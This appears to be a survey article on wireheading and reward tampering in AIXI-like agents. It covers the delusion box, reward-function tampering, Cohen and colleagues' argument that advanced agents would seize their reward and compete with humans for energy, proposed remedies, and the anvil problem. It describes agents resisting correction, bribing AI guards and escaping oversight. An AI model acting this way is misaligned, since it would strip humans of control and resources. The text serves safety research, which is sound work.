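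A reward-seeking agent that can still observe its environment can also protect its source of reward. In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the code can change only into that of a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box's output to 0. The reward-seeking agent can get a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, but less after the change. Its best policy is therefore identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. They argue that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box could behave the same way under reasonable circumstances. A goal-seeking agent would be harder to predict, but it might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

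This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. Drugs damage the person who takes them, but a brick on a button does no harm to AIXI. The danger is that someone will remove it. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 a step, the brick earns 1 a step, and at each step there is a probability p that people remove the brick and never reward the agent again. The normalized value of the brick is then

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

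where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and p = 10%, the brick is worth about 0.09, so AIXI keeps working. With p = 1%, it is worth about 0.50, the same as working. With p = 0.1%, it is worth about 0.91.

Hutter's guess would be right about an AIXI that people watch closely, but its good behaviour would show only that it doesn't yet expect to get away with the brick. Anything that lowers p from 1% to 0.1% is worth about 0.4 a step to it, which is its reason to act against the humans. That doesn't mean it would kill them. One sceptic in a later forum discussion suggested that building a spaceship and leaving with the button on board would be simpler and less risky for the machine.

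### Valuing the world and not the signal

Dewey's remedy was a "value learner", an agent that tries to satisfy a utility function it doesn't know at the start. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Value learners and wireheading* describes it as an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating that distribution on its history. The designers have to provide these rules, which determine what counts as evidence.

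Suppose the agent thinks people are equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. After it delivers a diamond, they will press the button with probability 0.9 if they want diamonds and 0.1 if they want rocks. A press then raises the probability that they want diamonds from 0.5 to 0.9. But a brick on the button holds it down whatever they want, so it leaves the probability at 0.5 and gains the agent nothing. This is true only if the rules distinguish a human press from a brick. If the rules count every press as human, the agent can manufacture evidence for whichever wish is easier to satisfy.

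In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that designers should define an agent's utility function over its internal model of the world rather than over its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he is confident are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are according to his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model wrong. An agent like this might experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works, but it wouldn't treat a false picture of happy dogs as evidence that the dogs were happy.

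In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard calls defining utility over the agent's model of the world the natural way to avoid wireheading. He accepts that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Problem with AIXI* argues that a utility function defined only over a sensory channel would have to work out the state of the world for itself, so it must either be wrong or have a second induction system hidden inside it.

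Hibbard's utility functions deal with false observations. Corrupting the source of the reward is a different problem, which Hibbard (2014) covers in a separate chapter of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. His later *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposed preventing it with agents that learn models of how they themselves calculate future value.

### Tampering with the reward function

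In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out which of these remedies remove the incentive to tamper, and under what assumptions. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase the reward it observes. To look for such goals, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists. For instance, an agent that gets the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain by tampering.

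Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

Each θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but they set the signs the wrong way round. Passing the user corrects the signs. With one diamond and two rocks available, an agent that accepts the correction can earn 1 a step. If it avoids the user, it can earn 2 by collecting only the rocks, or 3 by also flipping the diamond's sign and collecting everything. An ordinary reward maximizer therefore makes both signs positive and keeps them that way.

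Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the futures its plans would lead to and scores them with its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Flipping the sign of the diamond's reward then gains the agent nothing, because it still scores a future full of diamonds using the current negative reward.

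This leaves open whether the agent will let people change the function. If the agent foresees that its later self will pursue whatever function it then has, it will try to preserve the current one. In the grid, it avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks, an example of the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described. Designers can instead have the agent plan as if it will always follow its current function. That agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, but it also has no reason to seek correction, and it may make a later goal impossible to achieve.

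These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state of the world.

Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that resemble Dewey's value learners. These agents treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and user feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. Under similar assumptions, the only instrumental goal it can have for the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. Because the agent never observes the intended rewards, it can't learn from experience how far to trust the feedback, so the designers have to specify this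 in advance.

### Tampering with the function's input

Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't help if the agent can give that function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The best policy for an ordinary reward maximizer is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme case of this kind of tampering.

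One remedy is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If the agent's policy involves no chance, this history is enough to identify the policy exactly, so in principle a function could reward only the right one. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little practical use, since it would usually be easier to program the right policy directly.

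The other remedy, Hibbard's, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs. It works in the grid because the agent first sees the real diamonds and can later clear its lens, so keeping track of where the diamonds are helps its model predict future observations. In general, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by getting itself into belief states that the function misreads. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task.

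Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of these designs removes the incentive to tamper under reasonable assumptions, however capable the agent becomes. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They had not yet turned the designs into practical algorithms, and their analysis doesn't cover harmful side effects.

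AIXI can't adopt any of these designs without becoming a different agent. It receives its rewards as bare numbers, so it has no reward function to apply to an imagined future. Its designers would have to supply one, and to use Hibbard's remedy they would also have to define a diamond in terms of AIXI's beliefs. The programs that make up those beliefs only have to reproduce what AIXI has observed, so they may contain nothing that a person could recognize as representing a diamond.

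## The 2022 argument that advanced agents intervene in their reward

AIXI would put a brick on its reward button only if it had learned that its rewards depend on the button and not on the clean floor. As long as its users press the button honestly, its experience fits both explanations equally well. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would notice this ambiguity and run an experiment to resolve it, and that the result would lead it to compete with people for energy.

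### Two explanations for the same rewards

The argument's main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of measuring what people value. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a program that simulates the real world, so it has to learn for itself how its actions affect the number.

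Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent, and "proximal" means near it.) Other proximal hypotheses are possible, such as that the reward is whatever number travels down the wire from the program that reads the image. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would maximize its reward by improving the world.

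More experience of normal operation doesn't help the agent choose between the distal and proximal hypotheses. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 for the distal hypothesis and 0.1 for the proximal one. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly, so updating multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and they are still 0.9 and 0.1 after a million rewards.

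The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses against each other by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera. The designers, unlike the agent, therefore know the test's result in advance.

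*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) contains an earlier version of the argument that deals with AIXI directly. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about what determines its rewards, including the hypothesis that they depend on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since that hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually. The 2022 argument adds a reason why the agent would collect the data that favours this hypothesis.

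### Why a planner would run the test

The argument rests on six assumptions, and the first four lead to the test. Cohen sets out all six in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he also estimates the probability of catastrophe. He defends them at length in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

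The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. Cohen argues that a machine could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming equally good ideas about why a patient is depressed and what might help. If people can think of the proximal hypothesis, so can the agent. The assumption can fail for a system that does one narrow task well, since it may not need a hypothesis about its reward. Some critics go further and deny that trained agents aim at reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out what earns reward.

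Cohen and colleagues next assume that the agent understands what it could gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Such an agent would run an easy test if two hypotheses were both plausible and it had a long future ahead, but not if one were a billion times more likely than the other and it cared only about its next five rewards. Cohen thinks that an agent could hardly act very competently without choosing sensibly what to find out. But he still treats this as an assumption that could be false, because he and Hutter have designed a pessimistic agent that violates it.

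The third assumption is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis, meaning no strong preference for the distal one before seeing any data. Cohen expects this to fail for a program that only plays chess, because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is much simpler than a description of the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the winner. An agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen argues that an agent that dismissed it anyway would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and so be less capable.

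Designers might try to create such a bias deliberately. One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thought it worth investigating whether repeating this tactic could make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider.

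The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two hypotheses and loses little by doing so, whichever one is true. Cohen argues that only the test with the smallest loss matters, so anyone who says that a brilliant agent has no such test must rule out every test it could devise. The assumption fails if the agent cares only about the near future, because even a short test then uses up much of the time that matters to it. It also fails if the agent has stopped receiving rewards, because no experiment can then tell the two hypotheses apart.

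An example shows how the costs and benefits compare. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and earns 0.7 a step from ordinary work. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can take full control of the signal and earn 1 a step from then on. The test takes ten steps and earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ, the normalized value of testing, compared with carrying on working, is

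$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.7)\,\gamma^{10} \;-\; 0.7\,(1-\gamma^{10})$$

The first term is the expected gain and the second is the reward lost during the test. At γ = 0.999 the gain is about 0.030 and the loss about 0.007, so the agent runs the test. At γ = 0.99 the gain is about 0.027 and the loss about 0.067, so it doesn't. The gain and loss are equal at γ ≈ 0.996. The example ignores the time and risk of taking control, which would reduce the gain.

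As with seizing control, the agent's impatience protects people only if testing is slow. If the test took one step, the loss from running it at γ = 0.99 would fall to 0.007, and the test would be worth running.

A patient agent may also run the test when it starts with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. Under the universal prior, a probability of 0.1 against 0.9 means that the program for the proximal hypothesis is about three bits longer than the program for the other. If it were 20 bits longer, the agent would initially give the proximal hypothesis a probability of about one in a million. The ten-step test would still be worthwhile if the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), were longer than about 24 million steps, or about nine months at one action per second. Designers who rely on this bias would need to strengthen it whenever they lengthened the agent's horizon.

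### From the test to a catastrophe

Covering the lens with a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it would work like the brick on the button, but only until people removed the paper or switched the agent off. One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just edit the value stored in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that this would be a poor long-term strategy on its own, for the same reason.

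Whether the agent could stop people from interfering depends on the other two assumptions. The fifth is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out. In this case, that means lasting control over everything that threatens the signal. This is the loosest of the six assumptions, because the lack of an impossibility proof is only weak evidence that something is possible. It would fail for an agent whose actions provably could not affect anything outside a sealed room.

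An agent limited to text may still have enough choice of actions to intervene in its reward. Cohen cites a role-playing experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played a confined AI and tried to persuade people to give it wider access to the world. Two of the three agreed, although all had expected to refuse. Three conversations between humans can't show what a machine would achieve, but they are evidence against treating a text channel as a secure barrier.

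The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a suboptimal one in any game it is possible to win, in this case a contest for resources and infrastructure. Cohen considers this almost true by definition, since he calls an AI dangerously advanced only when it could take over the world if it tried. He makes no such claim about human-level systems. An agent that expected to lose would behave well for the time being, just as a closely watched AIXI would leave the brick alone. For this reason, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, doubt that tests of sufficiently capable agents would reveal the danger.

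The catastrophe comes from what the agent does after it has secured maximum reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a public summary by Cohen and Hutter, lists threats to the camera such as asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further. The agent would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, humans would have none left to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that the agent will always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors".

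The formula for the value of the brick shows why small risks matter to such an agent. Let p now be the chance per step that anything, not only people, ends the reward. At γ = 0.999, cutting p from one in a million to one in ten million raises the normalized value from about 0.9990 to 0.9999. This improvement is tiny, but nothing in the formula offsets it, because the agent's old job no longer earns it anything extra and using energy doesn't reduce its reward. One answer to how much control AIXI would seek is therefore that it would keep taking resources as long as they made its reward even slightly safer.

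That answer has a limit, because taking resources can itself be dangerous. Cohen said in the interview that an agent almost certain of maximum reward would become wary of things nobody has done before, such as taking apart its own computer. A war with humanity would also be untried. With p at one in a million, the agent above has a value of 0.999, so it would start a war only if its chance of winning were above 99.9%. If people posed a larger threat, with p at one in ten thousand, its value would be about 0.91, and a 92% chance of winning would be enough. The agent therefore has most reason to attack people who could stop it. It would attack people who hardly threaten it, just for their energy, only if it were almost certain to win, not just likely to.

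Other AI systems might not provide much protection. Cohen argues that guards trained on reward would also take control of their own signals if they could. A much more capable agent could offer to secure their rewards in return for their silence, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two evenly matched agents could share defences, since a defence against comets would protect both signals. He considers a contest between two agents with directly opposed goals unstable, because any small advantage could decide it. The argument depends on the guards meeting the same six assumptions. Guards that are myopic or imitate people would not have the same reason to accept the offer.

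### How much of the argument depends on AIXI?

Published abstracts of the 2022 paper describe its scope differently. In the journal's version, Cohen and colleagues consider "a formal idealized agent". The British Library catalogue's version refers to an advanced agent "with a learned goal planning in an unknown environment", which could describe many machines people might build.

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, but it can still fail to run the test if its prior wrongly predicts that testing would lose it a lot of reward, as in the known cases where it explores too little. The assumption about bias depends on the environment and on the universal machine that defines the prior. The other assumptions depend on the agent's horizon, its available actions and its environment, which AIXI's definition leaves mostly unspecified.

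For trained systems, all six assumptions are predictions. The energy argument also relies on near-exact maximization. AIXI would act on the difference between a value of 0.9990 and one of 0.9999, but a system whose value estimates were off by 1% could not reliably detect that difference. Such a system might still tamper with its reward, because the gain from 0.7 to 1 is large, but it might stop well before using all the available energy.

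Cohen and colleagues claim that the ambiguity arises more generally, because any agent that learns its goal from data receives those data through some physical process, and controlling that process is always a possible reading of the goal. They describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, in which a machine tries to serve a human goal that only the human knows. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues attribute the incentive to thwart human control to long-term planning agents in general, not only reinforcement learners. In a later paper on language models, Cohen, Hutter and others conclude more cautiously that sufficiently capable reinforcement learners would "likely" recognize an incentive to escape oversight, provided that their actions make escape possible and several other assumptions hold.

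### Ways out

Cohen and colleagues review five approaches that might avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. Four of them would remove at least one step of the argument.

A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future, so running tests sacrifices more of the reward it cares about. Cohen doubts that an agent with a one-hour horizon could take over the world in that time. But he warns that breaking the clock that ends the hour, if the agent could do it, may take much less time. He also expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead.

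An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does the same, so it has no reward to take over. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake. Cohen says he would most like people to use this approach, though he acknowledges that others in AI safety doubt it is safe. Its main drawback is that it offers no clear way to go far beyond human ability.

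Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, lies between imitation and maximization. A quantilizer acts like a person who happens to do unusually well, for example one whose results are in the top 1% of what people would achieve. In that case, it is at most 100 times as likely as a pure imitator to choose any given plan, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a human would have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of coming from the quantilizer.

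The imitation's predictions of human behavior are never certain. In a new situation, it may assign a one-in-a-million probability to a plan that no person would follow, because the plan can't be ruled out. If designers use only the top trillionth of outcomes to get superhuman results, that limit no longer protects against such a plan, and the quantilizer may choose it every time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a similar result about a method that they say all leading language models used at the time. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it on reward with a penalty for straying too far from its original predictions. The proof considers an ideal predictor based on the universal prior. For every program that predicts human behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some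 simple event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will maximize reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs, just as data from normal operation can't distinguish the box from the camera. If the second program is 30 bits longer, a reward maximizer can wait for the event and then maximize reward for a total penalty of at most about 30 bits, however much human data the predictor has seen.

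They also trained an agent on reward while constraining it to behave like Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral still gave simple behaviour some probability, and the agent exploited this, a result they call bad but not catastrophic. They concede that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure in their theorem. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over many possible actions.

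A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its reasonably plausible models predicts. Taking over the reward process would be a new kind of action, and some model would predict that it ends badly. Such an agent needs help to discover anything useful, so in Cohen and Hutter's design it hands control to a human mentor when every option looks bad. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proposed a simpler design. Designers still have to decide how pessimistic the agent should be. Cohen expects that such an agent could outperform people, because it could safely generalize a great deal from watching them.

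Inverse reinforcement learning offers the least protection. The agent observes human behaviour and tries to infer the goal behind it. It is meant to conclude that people act to get what they want. But their actions also cause a machine to record human-like actions, and the agent could conclude that this was the goal. It would then take over the machine to make sure such records kept arriving. Cohen thinks the agent might find this explanation somewhat less plausible than the proximal hypothesis about reward, but says the same problem affects both methods.

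Cohen rejects some other remedies, including Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs, which Everitt and colleagues also analysed. He thinks this works only if the agent already knows its environment, so people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. He also doubts that having a person approve every action would help much, because a plan to gain power already has to look harmless until it is too late to stop.

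After the paper appeared, Cohen added another approach that he thought might work, in which designers limit what the agent can learn about its goal. The simplest example is an agent that stops seeing its rewards, knows this, and maximizes the reward it would have received. It has no reason to run a test, since neither hypothesis predicts anything that it will observe. If it gave the two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would try to satisfy both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither aim can completely outweigh the other.

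Tom Everitt described a more complex version in 2018. His agent estimates the rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy that people know to be safe, and judges its plans using only the beliefs those rewards would have given it. The safe policy never tampers with the reward signal, so the agent's probabilities for the two hypotheses never change. Cohen considers this the most likely to work of the three existing proposals of this kind, but all three give the agent less opportunity to correct a mistaken idea of its goal.

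## Would AIXI drop an anvil on itself?

Cohen expected an agent that was almost certain of maximum reward to be wary of taking its own computer apart. But according to *Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would sooner or later crush their own hardware with an anvil out of curiosity, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

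If he was right, AIXI is a worse model of a dangerous machine than the arguments about power and reward suggest, because it might destroy itself before carrying out any plan against people. One LessWrong commenter remarked that a suicidally foolish AIXI would only be a waste of money.

### The missing hypothesis

The fullest version of the argument is *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong in March 2014. Bensinger presents Yudkowsky's case and adds his own points in reply to Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

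The programs in AIXI's formula can describe a computer and an anvil that crushes it. But they all receive AIXI's actions as input from outside, even after the computer is crushed. The formula's sequence of maximizations also assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every future step. AIXI therefore has no direct way to expect that crushing the computer will end its choices.

AIXI experiments only when it expects to gain reward by it. But if it has learned nothing that connects the box to its rewards, dropping the anvil appears to risk almost no reward, and even a slight chance of a benefit would justify it.

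Xia suggests giving AIXItl better information about itself by attaching a scanner that writes the states of its transistors to its input tape. Bensinger agrees that it could learn a great deal about its hardware this way, but says it would still calculate its future actions as if they followed from undamaged memories. He guesses that it might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil fell, perhaps more clearly without a gritty camera lens in the way, or to lift heavier objects without its clumsy robot body.

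Bensinger concludes that agents like AIXI are unlikely either to threaten humanity or to serve it well, because they would be bad at changing themselves safely.

### Can people teach AIXI to be careful?

Programmers could lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it picks up an anvil or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what its programmers consider deadly, but nothing about dangers they have overlooked. Mild punishments near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And if punishments come only when somebody's hand is close to the button, AIXI has a reason to try the cliff when nobody is there.

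Xia then proposes adding a special symbol for death to the outputs that AIXI's programs can produce. Bensinger replies that AIXI would never have seen the symbol, and that a program that produces it after the anvil falls is longer than one that carries on as before. The universal prior would therefore give more weight to the program without it. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, and who would hardly conclude from this that the next attempt will end the universe.

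The argument from length is not conclusive. The commenter Cyan pointed out that a program describing the whole physical world has to do something odd to keep producing normal observations after the anvil crushes the hardware. Suppose the program simulates the laboratory and reads AIXI's observations from the voltages in a particular row of capacitors. After the anvil falls, the shortest way to continue is to keep reading the same place, which now holds scrap metal. This would probably produce a constant signal or noise, and switching to a normal view of the laboratory would take extra instructions. Which continuation is shortest depends on details of the program, so neither side can settle the matter by appealing to simplicity.

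### Replies from people who work on AIXI, and others

Several critics answered that any agent that learns by trial and error can make an irreversible mistake before it has learned to avoid it, so the anvil has little to do with dualism. Proofs that such learners eventually do well often assume that no mistake is permanent. Cyan observed that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his children long ago if their parents hadn't watched them.

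Bensinger accepted the point about children, and said that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and later acquired one. He distinguished mistakes that come from too little data, which every learner makes, from mistakes that come from a biased starting point, which more data might never correct. He claimed that AIXI's prior is biased in this second way.

An anonymous commenter who researches AIXI denied that AIXI lacks the concept it needs. The commenter saw no real difference between AIXI's observations ending and AIXI receiving a fixed observation, "black", with a fixed reward, possibly the lowest possible one. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that behave this way. If AIXI learns that a crushed machine leads to black and the lowest reward, it will avoid being crushed, whether or not it has a concept of its own death.

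Another commenter, itaibn0, gave an example of how it might learn this. Suppose AIXI runs on machines in several cities, which share their data. When somebody destroys the machine in New York, AIXI can no longer see or act there. After this has happened in a few cities, AIXI can predict that destroying all the machines will leave it unable to see or affect anything. It then has reason to protect them if it needs to act to earn reward. The example depends on AIXI surviving the first losses, so it doesn't apply to an AIXI with only one machine.

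Marcus Hutter has argued to Cole Wyeth, a researcher on universal AI, that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He points out that people once believed they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth writes that Hutter also expects an agent to learn about its body by watching its own actions through its camera, as a person sees their hand holding a pen.

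Critics of this comparison replied that people also feel pain, so someone who believes in a soul still pulls their hand out of a fire. People who can't feel pain sometimes poke themselves in the eye to amuse their friends, jump off roofs, or walk on an injured foot until it becomes infected and has to be amputated. The survival of human dualists is therefore poor evidence that a dualist without pain would survive. One critic added that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because dying just after baptism looked like a shortcut to heaven.

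Wyeth answers that engineers can give AIXI something equivalent to pain. Anyone who builds an approximation of AIXI has to decide where its rewards come from, and sensors on a robot's body could lower the reward as damage approaches. AIXI would learn to avoid these signals long before it understood what they meant, and nobody would have to explain to it what "its body" is. The sensors would also keep working when no one is supervising, which deals with one of Bensinger's objections to punishment. They wouldn't help with dangers that give no warning. And because the signals lower the reward, AIXI would have a reason to cut the wires to the sensors, just as it has a reason to put a brick on its reward button.

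### Death as the end of observations

The theory contains something that resembles death, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Some programs in AIXI's mixture run forever without producing another output, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. The probabilities AIXI gives its possible next percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward) can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to a light coming on and 0.3 to the light staying off, and considers nothing else possible, 0.1 is missing.

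Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the probability of death is

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability were the probability of entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. Their result supports the anonymous researcher's claim that an end of percepts and an endless "black" are equivalent, but the reward in that state is 0, which is not always the lowest possible reward.

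The result applies to versions of AIXI that count the rewards received before the percepts stop. The original one-line formula adds up only futures that last for the agent's whole lifetime, so a program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it had already given. Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the two ways of calculating value are not equivalent.

Because the reward for death stays at 0, whether AIXI avoids or seeks death depends on the numbers its designers choose for the other rewards. An agent that expects 0.7 a step for as long as it lives will avoid death, because death gives only 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.3 a step, and death becomes the better option. If the agent's probabilities added up to 1, subtracting a constant from all rewards would never change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that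 already knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative, and chooses it if rewards are negative and an action that causes it is available.

They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem. If it couldn't reach its own hardware, for example, it might try to frighten people into switching it off.

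A further difficulty is that AIXI has to learn its environment, and it treats its own survival as evidence that it is safe. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which each step carries a 1% risk of death and another that is identical but safe. After AIXI survives 100 steps, the probability of the risky hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 27%, and after 500 steps it is below 1%. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever the true risk, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes.

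AIXI can still believe that paths it hasn't taken are deadly. In one example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless and continues to believe that it is deadly. An AIXI that has avoided anvils might therefore continue to believe that they are dangerous, while one whose hardware had survived many risky knocks would become bolder.

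### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may just make no prediction, in which case the gap represents ignorance about what comes next. On this view, the agent uses a family of probability distributions, each filling the gap differently, and judges a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable one. This calculation is called a Choquet integral.

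Their example of a "perilous" environment shows the difference. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use carries a 50% chance that the agent receives nothing and the interaction ends. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing 50% is interpreted as death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

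If the gap means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the worst possible reward at every later step, which is 1 here because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. Adding 0 to the possible rewards lowers the value back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two calculations agree whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

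Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 1 from every reward no longer makes the agent suicidal, because the worst possible reward also falls by 1. This removes an odd feature of the theory, but it may also make an agent careless, because an agent that would die if it took action 2 would wrongly assume that it would go on receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter also allow the designers to assign a value directly to every history, including those that end. Designers who interpret the missing probability as the chance of death could then choose how bad death is instead of accepting a value of 0. But they would still have to rely on AIXI to discover that an anvil causes death. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have justified the pessimism in their calculation, and they suggest that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be better.

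### An AIXI that recalculates its past choices

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they realized they were assuming different things about how AIXI behaves after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. AIXI's basic definition doesn't settle this, because an AIXI that works properly never produces such a history.

The natural assumption is that AIXI accepts the recorded actions and does the best it can from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game after watching a friend play badly. AIXI has learned something about the game, but the friend's bad moves are no evidence about whether its own moves will work. If engineers make AIXI act badly by putting electrodes in its chip, it will later treat those actions the same way, and so learn almost nothing about the chip.

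In 2024 Wyeth proposed an alternative in which the agent ignores the record of its actions. At each step, it goes through its percepts from the beginning, calculates the actions AIXI would have taken, and treats those as its past actions. If it calculates "right" but the camera showed its arm moving left, its hypotheses have to explain the mismatch as a fact about the world.

Wyeth proves a theorem about this version. Let μ be the environment and let f be a rule, possibly involving chance, for how tampering turns the agent's chosen actions into the ones that actually happen. Let μ_f be a modified environment that applies f to every action it receives. Then

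$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

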